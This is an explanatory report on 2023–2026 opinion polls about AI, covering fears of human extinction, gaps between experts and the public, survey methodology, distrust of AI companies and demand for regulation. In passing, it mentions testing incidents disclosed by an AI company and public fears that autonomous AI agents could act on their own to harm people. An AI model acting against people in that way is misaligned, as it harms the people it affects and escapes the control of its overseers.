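Most headlines are based on the 63% who fall into the first three groups. The largest of those groups chose "moderate", so "terrified" is too strong a word for the 63% as a whole. "Moderate" also has no fixed meaning, and someone who chose it might have had 2% or 40% in mind.

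Among the members of the public surveyed, 17% thought destruction almost certain, while only about 5% of respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 70% or more. The public therefore seems to contain a larger share of people who expect the worst. However, in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the public thought smaller disasters much less likely than experts did, so the typical member of the public may still be less alarmed about those than experts are.

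In Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity.

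As in the UCL survey, worry about misuse can include worry about a catastrophe, so the 52% doesn't clearly support the view that AI's dangers are ordinary. The 33% is more informative because it means a third of Americans were more afraid of what agents might do on their own than of anything people might do with AI. A few years earlier, specialists and science-fiction readers were the ones who worried about this.

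The summer's incidents and warnings probably drew attention to the question of human survival, but they did not make people noticeably more pessimistic about AI's effect on everyday life. In the September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good, little changed from Quinnipiac's March poll. Neither September poll includes earlier results for the same survival question, so we can't tell from them how much that fear grew.

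About half of the respondents to *Politico*'s poll thought AI leaders who said the technology could kill everyone believed it, while 26% called the warnings marketing. More people favoured pausing development (48%) than continuing it for its benefits (31%). But they were divided on whether to slow down if the United States might fall behind other countries, according to *Politico*'s report, quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026).

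Voters in both parties share this fear, though not equally. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. The two groups were equally likely to think destruction almost certain. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a bigger gap in a survey taken a few days later, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

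Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found no such gap in June 2025, when 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The parties may have moved apart since, and Trump gave his supporters a reason to discount the warnings when he dismissed them on 13 September. But Pew asked about AI in daily life, and the parties may always have differed more over whether the risks are very serious.

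### Do people fear AI, or some uses of it?

Pollsters usually ask about "AI", a term that covers Transpara, which reads mammograms, as well as Claude, a general-purpose chatbot. People's answers change a great deal when the question names a job for AI. In June 2025, Kennedy and colleagues asked what role AI should play in ten areas. For each area, some respondents were not sure or did not answer.

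| Task | AI should play at least a small role | AI should play no role |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 74% | 12% |
| Searching for financial crimes | 70% | 13% |
| Searching for fraud in benefit claims | 70% | 15% |
| Developing new medicines | 66% | 18% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 61% | 22% |
| Providing mental health support | 46% | 36% |
| Selecting jurors | 33% | 47% |
| Deciding how to govern the country | 27% | 60% |
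| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 19% | 66% |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 11% | 73% |

The same people had just rated AI's risks for society, so some who rated them high must also have supported particular uses. If 57% rated the risks high and 74% wanted AI to help with weather forecasts, at least 31% of adults did both (57 + 74 − 100). For new medicines, the figure is at least 23%. Worry about AI in general is therefore a poor guide to how people would react to a new tool at their local hospital.

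People seem to sort the tasks in the table by whether they involve analysing data or making judgements about human lives. Kennedy and colleagues draw roughly the same line, between heavy data analysis and personal matters. The difference between narrow and general AI seems to explain only part of the ranking. Weather forecasting and fraud detection, near the top, are well-defined jobs for which a company could build a single-purpose system, and governing a country, near the bottom, would need something very general. But people also distrust AI with matchmaking, a narrow task for which dating companies have used software for years, and with picking jurors, which is narrower still.

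The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, survey the British public about specific uses of AI because they expect opinions to vary by use. *How do people feel about AI?* (Tarran, 2023) reports that in their first survey, of 4,000 people in 2022, views of uses in healthcare and border control were broadly positive. People still worried about relying too much on the technology and about who would be accountable for its mistakes.

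The institutes added general-purpose language models and mental health chatbots to the second round of their survey, in November 2024, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025). The survey used a probability-based panel, according to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* Awareness among the 3,513 respondents ranged from 93% for driverless cars to 18% for AI in decisions about welfare benefits, according to Say's *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (2025). People are unlikely to fear a use they have never heard of, so low concern about AI in welfare decisions may not last once claimants learn about it.

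The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* concludes from these and other British surveys that people are more positive about well-defined uses with tangible benefits, such as assessing cancer risk. The institute wants Britain to adopt AI faster, so it has reason to welcome this finding, but the American results are fairly consistent with it. A clear benefit may matter more than a narrow design, though, since asking a general-purpose chatbot to explain a confusing hospital letter also has an obvious benefit.

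People worry about AI even when it is used for a purpose they approve of. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (July 2026) found that more people agreed that AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person (45.4%) than worse (34.9%). These views were much more positive than those Pew found when it asked about AI's effect on society. But 69.5% also expected harmful unintended outcomes, and 59.4% thought it would cross boundaries that should not be crossed.

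Poll results on general-purpose AI depend on which systems people have in mind. About half of Americans use chatbots, and far more users say the tools help their work than hurt it. A third of the public worries more about autonomous agents than about human misuse, and 63% see at least a moderate risk that "advanced AI" could destroy humanity. Attitudes therefore seem to harden as the systems become more powerful and less directed by people. However, these figures come from different polls asking different questions, and a chatbot user who reports saving time has not said whether a later version of the same model could be dangerous.

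Pew and the British institutes compared different jobs that AI might do, so their polls don't show whether people separate narrow from general AI. To test that, a pollster would have to keep the job the same and change the system. Half of a sample could read about software that only checks mammograms, and the other half about a general assistant that checks them equally well. If the second group were more worried, the system's breadth would be the reason. People in most countries would struggle to distinguish narrow from general AI unaided. In the spring of 2026, 69% of Americans told Ipsos that they had a good understanding of what AI is, but only 44% said they knew which products and services use it.

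### Worry outside the United States

Americans are among the most worried about AI in the 25 countries Pew surveyed. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports whether adults in each country were more concerned or more excited about AI. Outside the United States, Pew surveyed 28,333 people between January and April 2025, mostly by telephone in richer countries and face to face in poorer ones. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%. Israel and South Korea were the only countries where excited people outnumbered concerned people.

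For its 2026 AI Monitor, Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries from 20 March to 3 April. Unlike Pew, it included China. Ipsos asked separately whether products and services using AI made people nervous and whether they made people excited, so one person could agree with both.

| Country | Pew 2025: more concerned | Pew 2025: more excited | Ipsos 2026: nervous | Ipsos 2026: excited |
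|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 10% | 64% | 33% |
| Brazil | 48% | 10% | 41% | 52% |
| United Kingdom (Ipsos: Great Britain) | 39% | 13% | 62% | 29% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 14% | 43% | 76% |
| Kenya | 31% | 17% | not included | not included |
| Germany | 29% | 17% | 41% | 37% |
| Japan | 28% | 16% | 31% | 47% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 20% | not included | not included |
| India | 19% | 16% | 63% | 79% |
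| South Korea | 16% | 22% | 40% | 74% |
| China | not included | not included | 40% | 83% |

People can be both nervous and excited about AI. At least 42% of the Indians in the Ipsos survey felt both (63 + 79 − 100). The Japanese were among the least nervous but were only moderately excited. High nervousness was more typical of English-speaking countries than of rich countries in general. People in Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States were the most nervous, while Germans were no more nervous than Brazilians.

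Indians seem relaxed about AI in one survey and anxious in the other, most likely because the surveys reached different groups of people. Pew interviewed Indians in their homes and found that 14% had heard a lot about AI, 32% had heard a little, and more than half had heard nothing or gave no answer. About a quarter didn't answer the question on concern and excitement. A year later, 82% of the Indians in the Ipsos survey said they had a good understanding of what AI is. Public knowledge can't have grown that fast, so Ipsos must have reached a much better-connected part of the population. Its figures for Indonesia and South Africa probably have the same problem.

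Pew's survey is the better guide to whole populations in poorer countries, and it found less enthusiasm about AI there than indifference or ignorance. This casts doubt on the common claim that people in those countries are optimistic about AI. In Kenya, 49% had heard nothing about AI, and of the Kenyans with a view, more were mainly concerned than mainly excited. Across the 25 countries surveyed, national income was closely correlated with how much people had heard about AI (0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match). Income predicted concern much less well; Brazilians, for example, were far more worried than Germans or Japanese.

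Within countries, people with more exposure to AI are often more enthusiastic about it. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. Young Americans, however, have become more concerned even though they know and use AI more than older Americans do, and by 2026 a majority of them were mainly concerned.

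Nervousness about AI rose in every country Ipsos has followed since 2022. Nearly all of the rise came in the year after ChatGPT appeared, when Pew's American figures also jumped. Pew and Ipsos asked about AI in daily life and in products, so fear of a catastrophe might differ more or less between countries than these surveys show.

### Why some countries are more hopeful

In Ipsos's view, countries differ partly because people who hope to change their country's position in the world are excited about AI, while those with a comfortable position to protect are nervous. Excitement was strongly linked to the belief that AI would improve the national economy. Ipsos's explanation is sensible, but this link is weak evidence for it, because people who like AI for any reason will probably also expect it to help the economy. Their hope for the economy could therefore be a result of their excitement.

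Ipsos also links nervousness about AI to trust in government, and describes the United States as unusually low in trust and high in nervousness. Pew's results broadly agree, with 89% of Indians but only 44% of Americans trusting their own country to regulate AI effectively. Here too, low trust could cause nervousness or result from it.

China has attracted the most attention because its people are much more positive about AI than Americans are. In the Ipsos survey, 85% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 38% of Americans. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* accepts that the enthusiasm seems real but doubts that it means people are unafraid. Many Chinese families lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and an outsider can't tell whether someone is rushing to learn AI because they love it or because they fear being left behind again.

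Another explanation is that Chinese people hear less criticism of AI. The New York Times' *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026) reported in March that officials were promoting AI as an engine of economic growth and that censors had removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars. State media had compared taxi drivers who feared for their jobs to the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. But the government was also preparing a plan for AI's effect on employment and had ordered companies to stop users becoming dependent on AI companions. Xi Jinping had warned that AI must not "spiral out of control".

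Censorship can affect both what people believe and what they will tell a pollster, and a survey can't easily separate the two. But well-informed Chinese people also seem to be hopeful. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm to society, and only 7.5% disagreed. These students have more to gain from AI than a taxi driver does, so their optimism is a poor guide to how other people in China feel.

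Chinese respondents were willing to admit some worry, since 40% told Ipsos that AI products made them nervous, the same share as in South Korea, where people can criticize AI freely. Ipsos finished that survey seven months before *Qiushi* warned that AI might threaten human survival. If official opinion does affect how much worry people admit to pollsters, more Chinese respondents should say they are nervous in the next survey.

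## Whether public concern is informed and stable

Americans are much less hopeful about AI than the people who study and build it. Some researchers blame ignorance, and public misunderstanding of AI was among the five worries researchers named most often in the 2024 University College London (UCL) survey. If ignorance is the cause, people should worry less as they learn about AI and use it, but most of the evidence points the other way. Findings on how lasting the worry is vary more with the question pollsters ask.

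### Where experts and the public differ

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center study that asked the same questions of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year. The researchers found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, on subjects ranging from engineering to ethics, and keeping those who lived in the United States and worked on AI.

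| View | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
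| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |

Experts and the public differ most over what AI will do for the country and for them personally. Experts are as worried as the public about the technology's faults, such as false information and bias. Only about one in ten people in either group expected AI to be good for elections.

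Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, so the mostly male sample raised the overall figure. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still roughly three times the public's. But experts were more pessimistic about some jobs. For example, 62% of them expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

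O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL found a similar pattern when they compared the researchers they surveyed with the British public, using some questions from a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. Among researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers, but 36% of the public, did not think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives. When asked to pick harms from a list, however, both groups most often chose the same three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth most common choice was worse customer service among the public and less social contact among researchers.

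The researchers came from many countries and answered a year later than the public, so small differences between the two groups mean little. However, the team found no substantial difference between the views of the British researchers and those of the other researchers.

Experts who look optimistic in a simple poll may also see serious risks. Bao and colleagues (2025), whose survey O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, compared 2,352 AI scientists with a sample of the public. They used latent profile analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers.

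| Attitude to AI | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists was "ambivalent", meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. The largest group of the public was "ambiguous", which probably means they had no strong view of either. If so, the public includes more sceptics than the scientists do, but also many more undecided people.

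Experts were much more pessimistic in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), a small study published in November 2026, than in Pew's survey. The study compared 76 practitioners, who work on AI in universities or companies, with 212 members of the public. Both groups answered in 2025. About 83% of the public and 46% of the practitioners thought AI was having a negative effect on society. In Pew's survey, only 15% of experts were more concerned than excited.

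The questions differ, but how the study recruited respondents probably matters too. Loakman and Lin used university email lists, industry contacts, social media and a website where people answer one another's surveys, and they encouraged everyone to pass the survey on. This recruitment could easily attract people with a grievance. It could affect both groups, though, and the 37-point gap between them is close to the 39-point gap Pew found when it asked about the next 20 years.

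### Does worry come from ignorance?

The public expects AI to reach one software milestone later than experts do, which is some evidence against the theory that people fear AI because films and headlines have led them to overestimate it. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the eighth survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which also surveys the public. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May and asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

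The public also expected AI to matter less than the experts did. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who had also answered the question nine months earlier, the experts' average was now 8.06 and the public's was 7.25.

The public's expectations of AI already look too low. The public's median forecast for the longest task AI would manage by the end of 2026, at the same success rate, was three hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours was not much better.

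The panel's members of the public expected less of AI than the experts did, and they were also less optimistic about its effects. Only 42.0% expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Telling them how fast AI is improving might not reassure them, since the panel's experts think rapid progress makes a catastrophe several times more likely.

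Experts were also more likely than the public to think AI would make people better at solving problems (72.7% versus 48.6%). About two thirds of each group expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters.

People have gaps in their knowledge of AI, but filling those gaps could easily add to their worries. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They drew on publicly reported incidents to write 24 scenarios about an invented chatbot called Waso, and eight specialists judged which kind of failure each scenario showed. In one, someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks Waso for nut-free recipes.

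Participants were widely aware of failures in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts. They were often unaware of failures that begin earlier, when a company designs or releases a system, such as problems with how it collects data. People who don't know how a company got its data are unlikely to worry about it. The British public did put the use of data without consent among its top three harms, but respondents were choosing from a list. People may recognise a danger when it is named but miss it in a story about an ordinary chatbot.

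Knowing about AI and using it may have opposite effects on concern. Li and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while those who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. Working in technology outside AI doesn't seem to make much difference. About 30% of Loakman and Lin's public respondents had such jobs, and their answers did not differ significantly from everyone else's. However, with only about 60 people in this group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

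Americans' concern about AI has not fallen as their use of it has grown. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports that use rose from roughly a third of adults in 2024 to 49% in February 2026. Over about the same period, the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited stayed near half. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that concern rose along with use in Quinnipiac's polls. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults using AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, and the share expecting it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

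These totals combine users and non-users, so users could have become calmer while other people became more alarmed. One reason to doubt this is that young adults use chatbots more than older people do, and their concern has risen most. Also, 60% of adults who don't use chatbots cite a lack of interest, so fear isn't the main reason people give for avoiding them.

The gap between experts and the public may have as much to do with what each group stands to gain as with what it knows. Three quarters of the experts Pew surveyed expected to benefit personally, while more of the public expected harm (43%) than benefit (24%). In the April 2025 Quinnipiac University Poll, 60% of people in households earning more than $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, while 59% of those in households earning less than $50,000 expected more harm than good. Richer people also tend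 to have more education, so the split by income can't fully separate the effect of self-interest from that of knowledge.

Loakman and Lin suspect that self-interest affects opinions about copyright. Of the practitioners in their study, 31% thought companies should be able to train models on protected work without the owner's consent, compared with 4% of the public. They point out that practitioners can earn more or advance faster if AI develops quickly, while many other people think AI threatens their jobs. A translator who expects AI to reduce their income and an engineer who expects it to increase theirs could know the same facts about AI and both be right.

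### What people name without a prompt

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. But very few people bring up AI when a pollster doesn't mention it. Gallup regularly asks the open-ended question "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for AI. In every month from April to September 2026, 1% of Americans or fewer named the closest category, the advancement of computers and technology.

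Pew got a similar result when it asked 2,779 registered voters which one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). Economic issues came first with 29%, including 15% who mentioned the cost of living or affordability. Government ethics and reform followed with 9%, then immigration with 7% and healthcare with 5%. Pew listed every answer that at least 4% of voters gave, and AI was not among them.

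These results somewhat understate concern about AI. A person who fears losing a job to a chatbot may well answer "unemployment" or "the economy", which Gallup would count as an economic problem. Pew also finished its survey on 12 July, nine days before OpenAI disclosed the first of the testing incidents. But Gallup's figures for August and September, which cover the weeks after the disclosure, still didn't rise above 1%.

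Many people can be sincerely concerned about something that almost nobody puts first, as with AI researchers and extinction. The difference between concern and priority matters a great deal to politicians, because a candidate who ignored AI in the summer of 2026 would probably have lost few votes, whatever the polls on human survival showed.

People are also less worried about themselves than about the country. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers told Gallup they feared technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. In June, 71% of adults had told Pew that AI would reduce the number of jobs nationally. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Gallup asked only workers, and about technology in general, but many people evidently expect AI to take jobs other than their own.

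Americans get few signals from their parties about what to think of AI. Daniller and colleagues asked people which party they agreed with on each of twelve issues. On AI, 22% chose the Democrats, 23% the Republicans and 51% neither. The next highest figure for "neither" was 33%, on the budget deficit. Opinions about AI could therefore shift if the parties took clearer and more opposed positions, as they have on abortion and the climate.

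### How much opinion moves

Public opinion about AI's effect on daily life changed little between March and September, which is good evidence of stability. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life and 34% expected more good. When Quinnipiac repeated the question in September, after the testing incidents and the calls from company leaders for a slowdown, the figures were 53% and 34%.

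Answers to the same question had changed a lot in the year before. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting more harm rose by 11 points, the share expecting more good fell by four, and the share with no opinion fell by seven, from 18% to 11%. Much of the increase may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion, and less of it from people who had expected more good.

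Answers to other pollsters' questions have followed different trends. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports a quick change in answers to whether people have a favourable view of AI.

| Pollster | Answer | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | More harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
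| Gallup | More harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Pew | More concerned than excited | 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Navigator | Unfavourable view of AI | 51% (September 2026), 45% (October 2026) |

Navigator's favourable share rose from 42% to 46% in the same month, so the balance of opinion went from nine points against AI to one point in favour. Part of this ten-point swing may be chance. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, a common size, random error alone could move the balance by about eight points. A single change like this doesn't show that Americans have warmed to AI, but it is a reason not to treat any one month's figure as settled.

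Gallup and Quinnipiac offer people different answer choices, so their polls seem to disagree about whether most Americans expect AI to do more harm than good. Quinnipiac asks people to choose between more harm and more good, and 34% chose more good. Gallup also lets them answer that AI does equal amounts of both. In 2026, 52% of adults gave Gallup that answer and 39% said more harm, which leaves at most 9% for more good. Many people who lean one way when pressed evidently prefer a middle answer if they can have one.

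The pollsters used different samples, and Quinnipiac asked specifically about daily life, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording. To measure that effect, a pollster would give each version to a random half of one sample. The Forecasting Research Institute did something like this when it asked college graduates about extinction in two formats, and the answers differed enormously. Answers about everyday feelings probably depend less on how the question is asked, because people know whether they feel uneasy but have rarely had to estimate the chance of extinction.

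### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people went to a public event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, gave a 13-minute talk. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. People could answer an anonymous survey on their phones beforehand and again afterwards.

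In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares were able to match the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Each person estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) kept the same answer, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

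| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Gave a higher answer | Gave a lower answer | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, people in this audience who knew the arguments well gave much the same estimates as people who barely knew them, so fear was not linked to how much they knew. An hour of argument changed newcomers' opinions the most, as one would expect of people who had thought little about the subject. Their confidence in their answers also rose the most. The apparent fall among experts is based on two people and could easily be due to chance.

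The study can't show how the general public would react. Everyone in the audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and the results cover only about half of them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge both problems, and add that people may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. The study had no comparison group. Nobody asked the audience again a month later, so the change may not have lasted.

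The table is weaker evidence because the survey asked people only after the event how familiar they had been with the arguments. Someone shaken by the talk might have decided that they had known very little beforehand, which would exaggerate the link between inexperience and change.

### Random samples and volunteers

A poll can ask a good question and still get the wrong answer if it reaches the wrong people. In a probability-based sample, such as Pew's, the pollster picks people at random, so a formula can estimate how far chance is likely to have moved the result from the truth:

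margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. For a share of 50% among Pew's 5,410 adults, the margin is about 1.3 percentage points, or somewhat more after weighting. For a random sample of 212, it would be 6.7 points.

Loakman and Lin's 212 members of the public were an opt-in sample, meaning they volunteered, so the formula doesn't apply to them. Suppose half of a town worries about AI, and worried people are twice as likely to answer a survey about it. About two thirds of the replies will come from worried people, whether 200 people reply or 200,000. A bigger sample reduces random error but not this bias.

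Random selection reduces this bias but does not remove it, because people can refuse to take part. Loakman and Lin argue that Pew's use of a standing panel causes substantial response bias. But Pew at least invited its panel members at random, so the criticism applies more strongly to a survey that spread through Reddit.

Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, can depend heavily on who is asked. Kestin and Soares compared how three groups responded to its wording. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. At the event in 2026, 93% of the audience agreed before Soares spoke. The passage of time may explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it.

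Opt-in samples are still useful for some purposes, such as comparing how people respond to different kinds of failure. Li and colleagues can make this comparison fairly because they assigned participants to scenarios at random. Their results are a less reliable measure of how many Americans recognise each kind of failure, because people paid to answer online surveys may know more about chatbots than other Americans do.

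Nobody has a complete list of AI experts to survey. Pew therefore could not weight its expert sample to represent all AI experts, and McClain and colleagues state that the results represent only the experts who replied. Bao and colleagues had a response rate of about 8%, similar to the UCL team's. The 56% figure for experts is less reliable than the 17% figure for the public, although newspapers print them side by side.

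### Which findings are firm

The size of the gap between experts and the public depends heavily on which members of the public take part. Pew and the Forecasting Research Institute asked almost the same question about AI's effect on the United States over 20 years. The experts' answers were nearly the same, at 56% and 57.5% positive, but the public's were 17% positive in Pew's August 2024 survey and 42.0% in the institute's spring 2026 survey. Americans probably didn't become that much more hopeful in between, because Pew found only 16% expecting a positive effect on society in February 2026. The institute's public panellists regularly answer surveys about AI, which may attract people who are more comfortable with AI or make panellists more comfortable with it. The two surveys may also have offered different answer options.

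The public is still less hopeful than experts, and this finding is firm. It appears in random and opt-in samples, in Britain and the United States, and in surveys by teams with different opinions about AI. The finding that the public and experts agree about false information is nearly as firm. It is also safe to say that about half of Americans have been more concerned than excited about AI since 2023, and that very few consider it the country's main problem.

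The share of people who expect AI to do more harm than good is much less certain, because it falls from a majority to about two fifths when people can choose a middle answer. The finding that 73% were concerned about human survival comes from a single poll that suggested the danger to respondents, during a month of alarming news. It shows that most Americans don't dismiss the idea, but a poll in a month with less alarming news could produce a noticeably different number.

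## Trust in AI companies and what people want done

Large majorities of Americans distrust the companies that build AI and want binding safety rules for them. Most also doubt that their government can regulate AI well. Support for a particular measure can change by 40 percentage points depending on which alternative the pollster offers.

### Distrust of the companies

In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none at all. Only 3% had a lot.

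The poll came two weeks after several of those leaders called for a slowdown, but the distrust predates their call. In November 2025, *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the American campaign group Demand Progress, found that 70% of 2,257 likely voters distrusted AI developers to give safety enough priority, while 12% trusted them. Majorities of both Democrats (78%) and Republicans (58%) distrusted them.

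People trust companies in general somewhat more than they trust the companies' leaders. In February 2026, 59% told Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024. That question covers companies that buy AI software, such as hospital chains, as well as those that develop it. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but more than in 2023 or 2024.

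In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. Of those asked, 78% said more power for themselves, 78% said replacing human workers, and 71% said scientific and medical advances. At least 49% must therefore have chosen both power and scientific and medical advances (78 + 71 − 100). Many people evidently suspect the companies' motives without thinking their products are worthless.

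About half of the people in *Politico*'s September poll thought AI company leaders' warnings were sincere, so distrust of the leaders doesn't mean that people dismiss what they say. A person could reasonably believe a leader's warning and trust that leader less because of it.

### Doubts about the government

Pew Research Center asked the same questions about government and companies in 2024 and in February 2026. The table shows the share of Americans with little or no confidence in each. It groups independents with the party they lean towards.

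| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

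Doubt about the government rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by nine among Republicans. Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second, so some of this change probably reflects confidence in whichever party is in office. Opinion of the companies has also become partisan. Overall doubt about them stayed at 59% only because it fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats.

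The two parties' answers might reverse under a new president. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel from 24 to 28 September 2026. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. In the same survey, 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI.

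People in some other countries trust their regulators much more than Americans do. In Pew's 2025 international survey, Indians were about twice as likely as Americans to trust their own country to regulate AI, though the result doesn't show whether they also trust AI companies more.

### What people ask for

Most Americans want rules for AI. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important. 86% supported making developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that the poll covered 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September and that 81% put safety ahead of innovation.

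Quinnipiac also gave people four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. Thirty per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The other 23% chose one of the two remaining options or had no opinion. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026), based on a separate poll, similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they were optimistic about AI's contribution to science.

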